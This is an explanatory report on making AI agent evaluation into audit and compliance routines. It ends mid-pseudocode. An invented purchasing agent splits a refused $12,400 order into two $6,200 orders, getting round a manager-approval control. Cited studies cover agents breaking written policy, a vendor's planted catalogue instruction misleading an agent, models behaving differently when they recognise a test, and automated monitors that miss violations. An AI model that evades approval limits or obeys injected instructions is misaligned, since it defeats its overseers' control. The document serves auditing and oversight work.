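# Turning AI evaluation frameworks into organisational policy, assurance and compliance routines

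## What separates a research audit from an organisational routine

AI evaluation frameworks are methods for testing and measuring what AI systems do. Older ones mostly score a model's answers to questions. Companies now also use language models as agents, which work through tasks in many steps and act on other software, for example by placing orders, changing records or sending messages. To evaluate agents, researchers have built methods that examine the steps as well as the result and identify where an agent broke a rule.

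A company that wants to rely on such a method has to do more than run it: it also has to decide which rules count, how often to check, how many violations are too many and what happens to the agent's work in the meantime. Banks, aircraft makers and medical-device firms have made such decisions for decades, and much of the writing on AI agents draws on their practice.

### The run as the unit of audit

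A run is one execution of an AI system on a task, from the first input to the last action. The run record stores its inputs, outputs, tool calls (the agent's requests to other software), approvals, times and system versions. Test engineers use other words for nearly the same things. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls one attempt at a test task a trial and its complete record a transcript, trace or trajectory. In a test, someone has written down in advance what counts as success, but a run at work can often be judged only against the user's request and the company's rules.

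An auditor can judge an answer to a single question mostly from the answer itself, but an agent can reach the right end state by a forbidden route, which a score based only on the end state will miss. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service in which the agent works under a written policy. An automated judge (a model or program that labels run records) then read each transcript alongside the policy, looking for broken rules, invented facts, false reports of what the agent had done, ignored wishes and unanswered questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes had at least one such fault. No model scored above 24% when it had to succeed without any of these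 faults in four out of four attempts.

Some of those faults are closer to poor service than to rule-breaking. The judge was GPT-5, so it graded its own runs as well as the others. The range is rough, and newer models may do better, but even at the low end, more than a quarter of the passes would need another review.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result from a related benchmark, but the violations differ in seriousness. Of Claude's 140 runs with a perfect outcome score, 128 broke the protocol by sending the user text and calling a tool in the same message. Hardly any company would stop an agent for that. In 11 instances the agent did arithmetic in its reply without calling the required calculator, which is more serious when the sums are prices.

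The order of the steps matters as well. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. Both actions look fine in the log, but the log omits the steps between them: a policy check blocked a first email, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell a compliant run from one in which the agent got round the check.

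### A purchasing agent that splits an order

Take an invented company whose purchasing agent may buy supplies from approved vendors. Under company policy, purchases above $10,000 need a manager's approval. One morning's run goes like this:

1. An employee asks for eighty toner cartridges by the end of the month.
2. The agent compares quotes and finds the cartridge at $155, so $12,400 for eighty.
3. It submits one order for $12,400. The ordering system refuses it, with a message that orders above $10,000 need approval.
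4. It submits an order for forty cartridges, at $6,200. The system accepts.
5. It submits a second order for forty cartridges to the same vendor, again at $6,200. The system accepts.
6. It tells the employee that the toner is on its way.

The office gets its toner on time and at the right price, so the run gets full marks on any score based on the outcome, even though no manager saw the $12,400 purchase.

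Purchasing departments have seen human buyers use this trick. Under Louisiana State University's *Split Purchasing* rules, departments that split invoices may have to pay them from other funds and can lose their authority to buy. The US Army's purchase-card rules, under the heading *Split Purchases*, give a more precise test, defining a split purchase as intentionally breaking down a known requirement to stay within a limit. A cardholder who receives a $6,000 request on Monday and a $5,000 request from the same customer on Wednesday may place two orders with one vendor, because nobody knew of the second need when the first order went out.

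That pair of orders and the two toner orders look alike on a ledger. An auditor can tell them apart from the run record, because the request for eighty cartridges comes before either toner order. The word "intentional" is awkward for software, but an auditor can instead check whether the record already contained the full quantity when the agent made the first purchase.

### Evaluation, audit, assurance, compliance and control

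People use these five words loosely, sometimes as synonyms. It helps to ask who each one is for, what criterion it uses and what follows from it.

| Term | What it is | Who it is for | Criterion | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test or measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do | People who build, compare or buy the system | A score that the tester defines, such as the share of tasks completed | A number, on which nobody has to act |
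| Audit | An examination of evidence against a stated criterion that ends in a verdict | Whoever answers for the system's conduct, such as a manager or a board | A rule or standard that exists before the examination starts | Findings that someone has to accept or dispute |
| Assurance | The work of giving someone justified confidence in a claim about a system | People who rely on the system and cannot check it themselves | The claim, and the strength of evidence it needs | Reliance on the system, or a reason to withhold it |
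| Compliance | Meeting the requirements of a law, standard, contract or internal policy | Whoever set the requirement | The text of the requirement | A requirement met, or a breach to correct |
| Control | A measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted event | The team that runs the work | Whether the event still happens | The measure stops, flags or reverses an action |

In the toner case, an evaluation would give the agent a few hundred made-up requests and count the split orders. An audit would examine the one run and reach a finding, a single conclusion such as "the run broke the approval rule". The refusal at step 3 was a control, and it worked as its builders intended by comparing one order with one limit.

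The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines a control as any action to manage risk and make an organisation more likely to reach its objectives, so a line in the agent's instructions qualifies, but it is a weak control. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing chatbots in a simulated company. Their instructions included an environmental rule for purchases over $1,000, and the vendors that satisfied it cost nearly twice as much as the rest. When the rule was a plain command with no competing pressure, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine small, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, while that of several other models did not change. Across the study's conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These chatbots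 only chose a vendor for a single purchase, so the figures do not show how often an agent with ordering rights would split an order. They are still reason enough not to rely on instructions alone to enforce the approval rule.

Casovan and Güçlütürk, in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, describe assurance as a broader and deeper evaluation than compliance, because confidence in a system requires more than checking it against set requirements. An organisation can also comply without being able to show it. Koch and Wellbrock (2026) give their own example of a purchasing agent in *Beyond Task Success*. In one variant, the agent stops for approval and receives it, but the record does not identify who approved the purchase. The organisation therefore cannot show a third party that the purchase was proper, even if it was.

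The meaning of "audit" is not settled. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a narrower sense of the word from accounting. They use it for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong. Assurance also covers the process behind the outcomes, continues through the system's life and aims at improvement. By "process" they mean how people designed, built and deployed the system, not the steps of a run.

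### What a routine needs

A research framework usually supplies a taxonomy of failures, a scoring method and a dataset to score. Cao and colleagues provide or use all three. Their taxonomy distinguishes, for instance, an action that breaks policy from a false statement about what the policy is. Their scoring doesn't count a success that includes a violation, and their data are the τ-bench tasks. A company could use the same kind of judge on its purchasing agent and produce a list of suspect runs fairly soon, but producing the list would not make anyone act on it.

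To become a routine, the method also needs an owner, a schedule, a threshold, an action, a record and a review. The owner is a named person, here perhaps the head of purchasing, who has to respond to each finding.

A hypothetical case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows why the frequency of review matters. A manufacturer's agent may reorder consumables for up to 50,000 rupees an order. A vendor plants an instruction in its catalogue page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent follows it. The agent then buys at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. Each order is within the limit, but together they could total up to two million rupees. The same arithmetic applies to real agents. If the orders were evenly spaced, a weekly review would have caught the problem after about ten of them.

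Research has least to offer on thresholds, because they depend on the deployment. Nian and colleagues define an auditable run by a set of minimum scores and leave the values to whoever deploys the agent. For the toner buyer, one split order is probably enough to act on, but messages that mix text with a tool call might never be, however many the judge finds.

The company could, for example, hold the second order, ask a manager to look at both, or withdraw the agent's right to order. It is better to choose among these actions beforehand by setting a trigger, a rule that links defined evidence to a defined action. The routine then keeps its own record of who saw the finding, what they decided and when. All this requires a run record complete enough to support a verdict.

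Review means rechecking the routine itself, because limits, models and suppliers change. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit. A review that tested a change of limit would have exposed the fault, and a simple fix is to have the agent ask for confirmation before it commits. The review should also test any change of model, because Okamoto and colleagues found a 46-point spread between models under identical rules.

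*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them then at Google, is the best-known early attempt to build this kind of work into a company. It proposes an internal audit process with five stages, each with its own documents. In scoping, auditors review the intended use and its likely social impact. In mapping, they identify the people involved and start a list of ways the system could fail. They gather documentation on data and models in artifact collection, and probe the system for the most important failures in testing. In reflection, they turn the results into a risk analysis, a repair plan and a summary report. Raji and colleagues illustrated the process with two invented products, a smile detector for photo booths and a screening tool for child abuse, and called the work "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Their process centres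 on a product before launch, whereas an audit of runs examines what an agent does at work. Raji and colleagues' process also leaves two large decisions to the organisation: which systems to audit and what level of performance is acceptable. They conceded that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit.

### Who does the work

Many organisations deal with that shared interest by separating roles, usually under the Three Lines Model. The IIA published the model in 2020, and the current version, in its *Statements of Position*, dates from July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises it for an accounting firm's clients. Managers and operating staff form the first line, and own the risks of their daily work and the controls on them. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges.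 Internal audit, the third line, gives the board independent assurance and makes no management decisions.

For the purchasing agent, the first line would be the purchasing department and the engineers who maintain the agent. They would run the approval check, read the daily findings and deal with the split orders. Compliance staff would say what the $10,000 rule means, including whether it covers two orders on one request, propose thresholds and watch for a backlog of findings. Less often, internal audit would sample runs and test whether the checks catch what they should and whether anyone acted on the results.

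The separation limits who can give assurance. Under the IIA's earlier paper on the model, internal auditors decline to give assurance on activities for which they have, or recently had, responsibility. An audit team that builds the automated judge because nobody else has the skills therefore can't give the board assurance on it. Second-line staff can't fully replace the auditors in this role, because they remain part of management whatever their reporting lines. Small firms may have no internal audit function, and the model allows them to combine first- and second-line roles.

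The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains much the same scheme for AI developers. *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists five levels of responsibility in the code: a supervisory body, executive management, the operational teams and, where they exist, internal and external assurance providers.

Dividing responsibilities between teams is easier than getting the teams to share what they know. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. Sixty per cent of organisations had not begun to integrate this work or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature arrangement. When the teams work separately, purchasing staff can keep correcting split orders one at a time while compliance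 staff, who could close the gap in the rule, never hear about them.

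## What a run must record, and how far a verdict on it can be trusted

The run record holds the request for eighty cartridges, the refusal and both orders of forty, so an auditor can show that the purchasing agent split the toner order. Many agent systems store less than that, or store it in a file that their operators can edit. A company with thousands of run records will leave most of the reading to an automated judge, which also makes mistakes. A verdict can therefore be wrong because the record is incomplete or has been altered, or because the judge misreads a sound record.

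### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start with the parts of a defensible verdict: an action, the context in which the agent took it, a decision on whether it complied with a stated policy, the person or component responsible, and some guarantee that nobody altered the record. Each part depends on a condition that the toner run might not meet.

*Action recoverability* means that the record holds enough detail to reconstruct every action that matters under the policy. If a log lists all three of an agent's calls to the ordering system but omits quantities and amounts, an auditor can't tell whether the agent bought eighty cartridges or a few boxes of pens. Nian and colleagues measure separately how many of the relevant actions appear in the record and how many of the required fields are present for each one. This log would score 100% on the first measure and badly on the second.

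*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the stages of a run, including retries, refusals, approvals and handovers. If the record omitted the refusal at step 3, the toner run would appear as two accepted orders for $6,200. The auditor could still add them up, but would have no evidence that the agent had run into the limit before it split the order. Such gaps are hard to notice because an unrecorded approval looks the same as one that never happened. Markers at the start and end of each stage might help, though Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

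*Policy checkability* requires the record to contain the fields on which the rule depends. If the approval rule covers split orders, the auditor needs something that ties both orders to one request, such as a request number. Without it, the auditor cannot check the total per request. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results, which are comply, violate and undecidable. They also prove that if a required field is missing from every step that could supply it, the policy is undecidable however many events the system logs. A dashboard that counted undecidable runs as passes would show the highest compliance rates for the agents with the least complete records.

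*Responsibility attribution* links an action to the chain of people and components behind it. Suppose the company's agent hands the ordering to a second agent, built by a software supplier, and only the second agent's account appears on the orders. If the first agent asked for two lots of forty, the company has to correct it, but if the second agent split the order after the refusal, the supplier has to make the correction. A record without the handover still supports the finding but doesn't show who should act on it.

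*Evidence integrity* underlies the other four. If purchasing staff can edit the log, a clean record of the toner run proves little, because the department that would have to answer for the split could have deleted the refusal.

The scheme works only for rules that a program can check, so it cannot cover a rule such as "Treat suppliers fairly". Nian and colleagues also concede that they have not yet audited a deployed system from end to end, and that their supporting experiments use their own tools.

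Those experiments suggest that good records need not slow an agent down. One tool intercepts each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It was more reliable at recording which component made a call than who had originally asked for it. Privacy is a harder problem, because full records can conflict with the legal duty to keep as little personal data as possible, and Nian and colleagues offer no worked-out way to reconcile the two.

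Reconstructing a run later is a poor substitute for recording it. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. With all the agents' names removed, it identified the right agent only 21% to 24% of the time, compared with 4% at most for the alternatives. The method also cannot show whether anyone followed the policy.

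### The minimum action-evidence bundle

Koch and Wellbrock turn similar demands into a list of seven items that a system should store for every action that changes something in the outside world. They derived the list from a review of 24 sources and have not tried it in a deployment. Here it is, filled in for the second toner order:

| Element | What it holds | For the second order of forty |
|---|---|---|
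| Delegated identity and authority scope | Who the agent acts for, and what it may do | The agent's account, the employee who asked, and authority to buy up to $10,000 without approval |
| Policy identifier and decision record | The version of the rule, and the result of the check | The current approval rule; "allowed", because $6,200 is under the limit |
| Pre-action state reference | The state of the relevant systems at the moment of decision | The budget and vendor list, and the first order, already accepted |
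| Proposed action and resolved parameters | The exact call, beyond the user's general request | Forty cartridges at $155, with the vendor's name |
| Mediation outcome and exception path | Whether a control or a person approved, changed or overrode the action | No approval and no exception |
| External side-effect handle | A reference to the result in the outside system | The purchase-order number |
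| Trace linkage and optional attestation | A link to the rest of the run and, where needed, proof that a check really ran | The run number, which leads to the request, the refusal and the first order |

The third and last rows matter most in this case, because a system could fill in the other five for each order and both purchases would look proper. The refused order changed nothing outside the system, so a company that stored the bundle only for completed purchases would have no bundle for it. The bundle can record a refusal, since "blocked" is one of the possible results of a policy check.

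In the policy row, it is safer to store the approval rule itself, or a fixed copy that the version number points to, than a version number alone. If the company rewrites the rule in March, a version number from January helps only if someone kept the January text. Legal record-keeping duties, such as the one in the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, are separate and don't replace any of these fields.

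### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the one before, so an edit to an old entry breaks every later link. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed an entry. Nian and colleagues rank logs on a scale built from these tools. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 lets the system add entries but not change or delete them, level 2 chains them, and level 3 signs them so that an outsider can check the log without trusting the system that produced it.

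None of this makes a record true. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, examines what each of the usual mechanisms supports. A hash supports the claim that the stored record matches the one originally hashed. A signature supports the claim that a certain key signed it, provided nobody stole the key. If the company deposits a hash with an outside timestamping service, it can show that the record existed by a certain date. A recorded approval supports the claim that someone approved, but the auditor has to check separately that this person had the authority, and the record can't show that they understood what they were approving.

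The toner run could have a level 3 log with valid signatures and matching hashes throughout, and the purchase would still have broken the approval rule. The agent could also sign a false entry, such as a record that a manager had agreed by telephone.

An intact chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. Someone who controls an unsigned log can delete an entry and recompute all the hashes after it. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol for this kind of evidence, has an independent witness sign the latest hash and the length of the chain. After that, the company can't shorten or rewrite the log up to that point without causing a mismatch. The witness's signature doesn't show whether every event was logged in the first place.

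For those, Brömme proposes dividing the number of expected events that have a valid record by the number of events that should have occurred. The second number has to come from a source other than the log, or events missing from the log will be left out of both numbers. The purchasing company could take it from the ordering system. If that system shows 1,000 orders from the agent's account and 990 have a matching run record, coverage is 99% and the other ten orders need to be explained. Even full coverage would not rule out a purchase on a vendor's own website, which the company might find only by checking invoices.

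Abak also separates four facts that logs tend to merge: a decision, the delivery of the instruction, its execution and its effect. For example, a manager approves an order, the ordering system receives it, the system places it, and the toner arrives. Each later step can fail even if the one before it succeeded. The protocol compares a hash of the authorised action with a hash of the executed action, so an approval for forty cartridges followed by an order for eighty shows up as a mismatch. If either record is absent, the comparison returns "missing" instead of a pass.

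Who keeps the log matters as much as the cryptography. Brömme argues that the teams and software that run the agents should not also control the logger, the signing keys and the audit. In the purchasing company, the security team could hold the log and the keys, and give the purchasing department read-only access to the log.

### HarnessAudit

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a similar separation into HarnessAudit, a framework for testing agent harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, passes messages between agents and decides when a run ends. Every run goes through three phases.

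1. **Setup.** A task file describes the goal, the agents' roles, the tools, the data and the permissions. From the same file, a program derives the audit rules and a list of checkpoints for completing the task. The agents see their goal, instructions and tools, but not the rules or checkpoints.
2. **Execution.** The agents work with simulated services or, in software tasks, with real files in an isolated workspace. The framework logs tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents, and keeps the state of the environment before and after. It scores nothing yet.
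3. **Judging.** Once the run has ended, the framework loads the hidden rules and compares them with the log and the final state.

Liu and colleagues wanted evidence from channels that the agents could neither manipulate nor anticipate. An agent's closing message, such as "the toner is on its way", is weak evidence of what it did because it leaves out the steps the agent took, and an agent that could read the rules might work around them. However, the log for the ten main configurations comes from session files that the harness itself writes, so an auditor still has to trust the harness.

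The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, ranging from 40 in finance to 10 in software engineering. The requests are all harmless, but the tasks are difficult because nearby files or tools are off limits, such as another customer's file or a tool that belongs to a colleague's role. Tasks involve 4.6 agents on average. For each role, the task file divides the tools into required, forbidden and unnecessary. Liu and colleagues ran seven models in the open-source harness OpenClaw, two Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex.

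The adherence scores follow fixed rules. A task starts at 1 in each of three channels (tools, resources and information flow) and loses 0.30 for each serious violation, such as calling a forbidden tool, and 0.15 for each minor one, such as calling an unnecessary tool. Four serious violations reduce the score to zero, its minimum. The overall score is average adherence multiplied by a weighted sum of task completion (0.7), the validity of the actions (0.15) and stability under disruption (0.15).

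| Configuration | Tools | Resources | Information flow | Task completion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| GLM 5V Turbo in OpenClaw | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.6 in OpenClaw | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
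| Qwen 3.5 Plus in OpenClaw | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

(The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, which conflicts with the 0.41 in its own results.)

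Resources were the weakest channel in all ten configurations. The agents mostly chose plausible tools and then used them on records they should have left alone. In every harness, more than half of the agents in an average task committed at least one violation. In a separate comparison, single agents did better than teams, scoring 0.91 for tools and 0.85 for resources against the teams' 0.64 and 0.63. Disruption hurt every system, and no configuration scored above 0.24 out of 1 for stability when Liu and colleagues planted hidden instructions in the material that tools returned.

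These figures aren't rates of harm, because a call to a tool that the task didn't need counts as a violation, and a repeated call counts every time. Longer runs therefore have more chances to lose points, which may partly explain why systems that complete more also break more rules. GPT-5.4 judged the validity of the actions, the stability scores and some of the completion checkpoints, although it was also one of the models under test. The adherence scores don't have that problem. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

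A company can follow the same order as HarnessAudit, first applying fixed rules to a log that the agent can't alter, then using a model as judge only for what the rules can't settle. For example, a fixed rule can add up all the orders on one request, but it can't easily detect whether the agent's message misled the employee.

### How often automated judges are right

Researchers have recently compared several automated judges with human readers of the same runs, and the errors go in both directions.

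In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pose as a customer and look for policy violations by a flight-booking agent. To check their automated judge, they had people label 207 policy instances. The people found violations in 42 of them (about 20%), while the judge flagged 77%. The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations but also raised 121 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its flags were right. The team later rescored its results with fixed rules.

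A panel of three newer models erred the other way. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares verdicts from Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with human labels on 30 runs from ClawsBench, a benchmark of office tasks. The panel agreed with the human labels on 24 of the 30 runs but found only one of the five violations. Raw agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. Here, a judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed on 25. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.14. With only five violations in the sample, the result is statistically compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

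The human labels aren't perfect either. The two people who labelled those runs agreed on 27 of 30 before discussing their differences (kappa 0.52). Where the written rule is ambiguous, some of the judge's "errors" are disagreements about what the rule means.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests three model judges against the majority vote of three annotators on 200 instances from coding agents. The judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read or whether it had damaged its environment. They had difficulty judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined result. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle real transactions, similarly distinguishes faults visible in a single turn from faults that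 depend on several turns. A split order is one of the harder faults to detect, since each order is fine by itself.

Some judges never see the relevant evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each copy. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals just as often because the text it received was identical. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, and here the difference was zero. It rose to 0.69 when the judge received every step but was told to assess only the reply, and to 1.00 when it was told to check each step. The perfect score comes from a small, orderly simulation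 and is unlikely to hold for messier records. The subtraction takes little work, though, and any company can do it with its own runs.

For the purchasing agent, this means testing the judge on each rule separately. Staff could copy a few hundred real runs, insert split orders, missing approvals and false statements into the copies, and count how many of these faults the judge catches and how many clean runs it flags. Inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so people should also label a sample of ordinary runs.

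### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If 100 of 100,000 runs break a rule, a judge that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 95 runs correctly and 1,998 wrongly. Both rates are far better than those of the judges above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 95 | 5 | 100 |
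| Did not break it | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 flags, 95 (4.5%) are correct. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes about 174 hours, nearly all of it spent on runs that didn't break the rule. Most of the flags are wrong because violations are rare. If 5,000 of the 100,000 runs broke the rule, 71% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

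The flags are still useful, because a flagged run is about 45 times as likely to contain a violation as a run picked at random. But a single flag is weak evidence against a run, and a company that blocked every flagged purchase would mostly block proper ones. A second check on the flagged runs helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first check but its errors were unrelated, about 130 flags would remain, of which 90 would be right. Two prompts to the same model are unlikely to be that independent, but a fixed rule that adds up the orders on each request probably comes closer. How many confirmed findings should lead to a pause is a separate decision.

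The five missed violations are harder to find because they are among nearly 98,000 unflagged runs. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have about a 5% chance of finding even one.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of how often the agent breaks the rule. *Catching One in Five* recommends using the judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality of an agent, and the correction should also account for the false-alarm rate. If *q* is the share of runs flagged, *s* the share of violations that the judge catches and *f* the share of clean runs that it flags, the estimated violation rate is (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In the example this gives (0.02093 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the true false-alarm rate were 1.9% and the company believed it was 2%, the same number of flags would mean a real violation rate of 0.2%, twice the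 estimate. Few companies will know their judge's false-alarm rate to a tenth of a percentage point. When violations are rare, careful human review of a sample of the flags gives a better estimate of their number than the formula.

### What 300 clean runs show

If a company runs its agent 300 times before release and finds no violations, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper bound is to divide three by the number of clean runs, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

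The agent in the earlier example broke a rule in 100 of 100,000 runs. It would complete a 300-run test without a violation about three times in four. At 100,000 runs a year, even a rate just under the 1% bound would mean nearly 1,000 violations.

The bound also holds only if the judge or a human reader would have noticed any violation. If the judge catches only one violation in five and nobody else reads the runs, 300 runs without a flag put the violation rate below about 5%, not 1%.

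Test runs also have to resemble real use. The toner agent split its order only after the ordering system refused one. If one request in fifty exceeds the $10,000 limit, 300 typical requests contain only about six chances to split an order. If the agent splits none of those six, the company can conclude only that the rate of splitting among such requests is below about 39%. Testing 300 requests above the limit would tell the company much more, but it would then have to report the result as a rate for large requests alone. OpenAI similarly concluded that tests should match real runs in both mix and length, after incidents with a long-running model led it to pause the model's internal deployment. A bound established for one version of a model also doesn't automatically apply to the next.

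### When a model recognises the test

A test that copies the mix and length of real requests can still mislead if the model works out that it is being tested and behaves differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, discusses evidence for this in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and its misaligned behaviour increased. Suppressing the features may also have affected the model in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate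 how much awareness of the test had improved the original scores.

OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, much like the refusal in the toner run. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

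A company can't correct for test recognition by adding a safety margin, because it doesn't know whether the test overstates or understates the risk. An agent that takes the refusal for a test of obedience might ask for approval, while one that takes it for a test of persistence might look for a way around it. Neither result shows what the agent will do in ordinary work with a real vendor. The 300-run calculation still holds for the test itself, but it doesn't support the same conclusion about real use.

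Evidence from real use reduces the problem. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave in deployment. A purchasing department could similarly run a new version of its agent on last month's requests, using a copy of the ordering system with the real vendors, prices and error messages. The copy has to be realistic, because a vendor who answers instantly at midnight may be enough to reveal that it is a test.

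Developers use other methods alongside such tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring in training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Outsiders have fewer options because, as OpenAI notes, real conversations are private and developers usually cannot share them. But a company that deploys an agent already has the records of its own runs, so it can have people read a random sample every week, including runs that the judge passed.

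## Turning written policy into checks

An auditor with a complete run record still needs a rule to check it against. Companies write their policies for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. Before a program can enforce a clause, someone has to decide exactly what it means, and some clauses can never be written as code.

### Which clauses a program can enforce

Koch and Wellbrock sort clauses with four questions:

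1. **Observability.** Can the system detect the event before it happens, or as it happens?
2. **Decidability.** Is the rule clear enough for a program to apply?
3. **Timeliness.** Can an intervention come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
4. **Attestability.** If prevention is imperfect, can an auditor still reconstruct what happened?

If the answer to the first three questions is yes, the company can enforce the clause while the agent runs. If any answer is no but the evidence survives, the company checks the clause in a later audit. When people disagree about what the clause means, a person has to judge. When nobody can observe the event or reconstruct it afterwards, the company has to address the requirement in advance, through system design or the choice of supplier.

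Applied to their purchasing agent, the questions give these results:

| Clause | Where the company settles it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | While the agent runs | The result of a vendor check before each order |
| Purchases above a threshold need a person's approval | While the agent runs, with a later audit | The approval, who gave it and when, and which rule applied |
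| The agent may use only purchasing systems | By design, and while the agent runs | Limited access rights, and a log of refused attempts |
| Supplier ranking should be fair and open to challenge | By human judgement, with a later audit | A periodic audit report and a register of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something must be traceable | By a later audit of evidence captured during the run | A complete evidence bundle for each action |

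Mistakes in placement can make a control too loose or too tight. In one of Koch and Wellbrock's variants, the agent reads an outdated vendor record and sends a normal-looking order to a supplier that is no longer approved, because nothing ties the vendor check to the moment of ordering. In another, a blanket ban on vendors outside the catalogue stops a legitimate emergency purchase. Koch and Wellbrock leave for later research whether two people would sort the same clauses the same way.

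Programs may be able to enforce a large share of policy clauses. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the safety and security requirements in three agent benchmarks covering customer service, in-car assistants and medicine. Fixed rules could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to a tool call. When the same requirements appeared only in the agent's instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Fixed rules removed these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

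Ordinary company policy would probably score lower than 74%, because Hong and colleagues chose benchmarks with unusually precise policies. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no verifiable requirement.

### The $10,000 rule as a check

The approval clause reads: "Purchases above $10,000 need a manager's approval." Compliance staff first have to settle whether the amount includes tax, which managers count and whether approval may come after the order. Suppose they choose the price before tax, a list of named managers, and approval before the order. Nobody asks what a "purchase" is, so the programmer takes it to mean an order:

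```
check(order):
    if the amount is missing:
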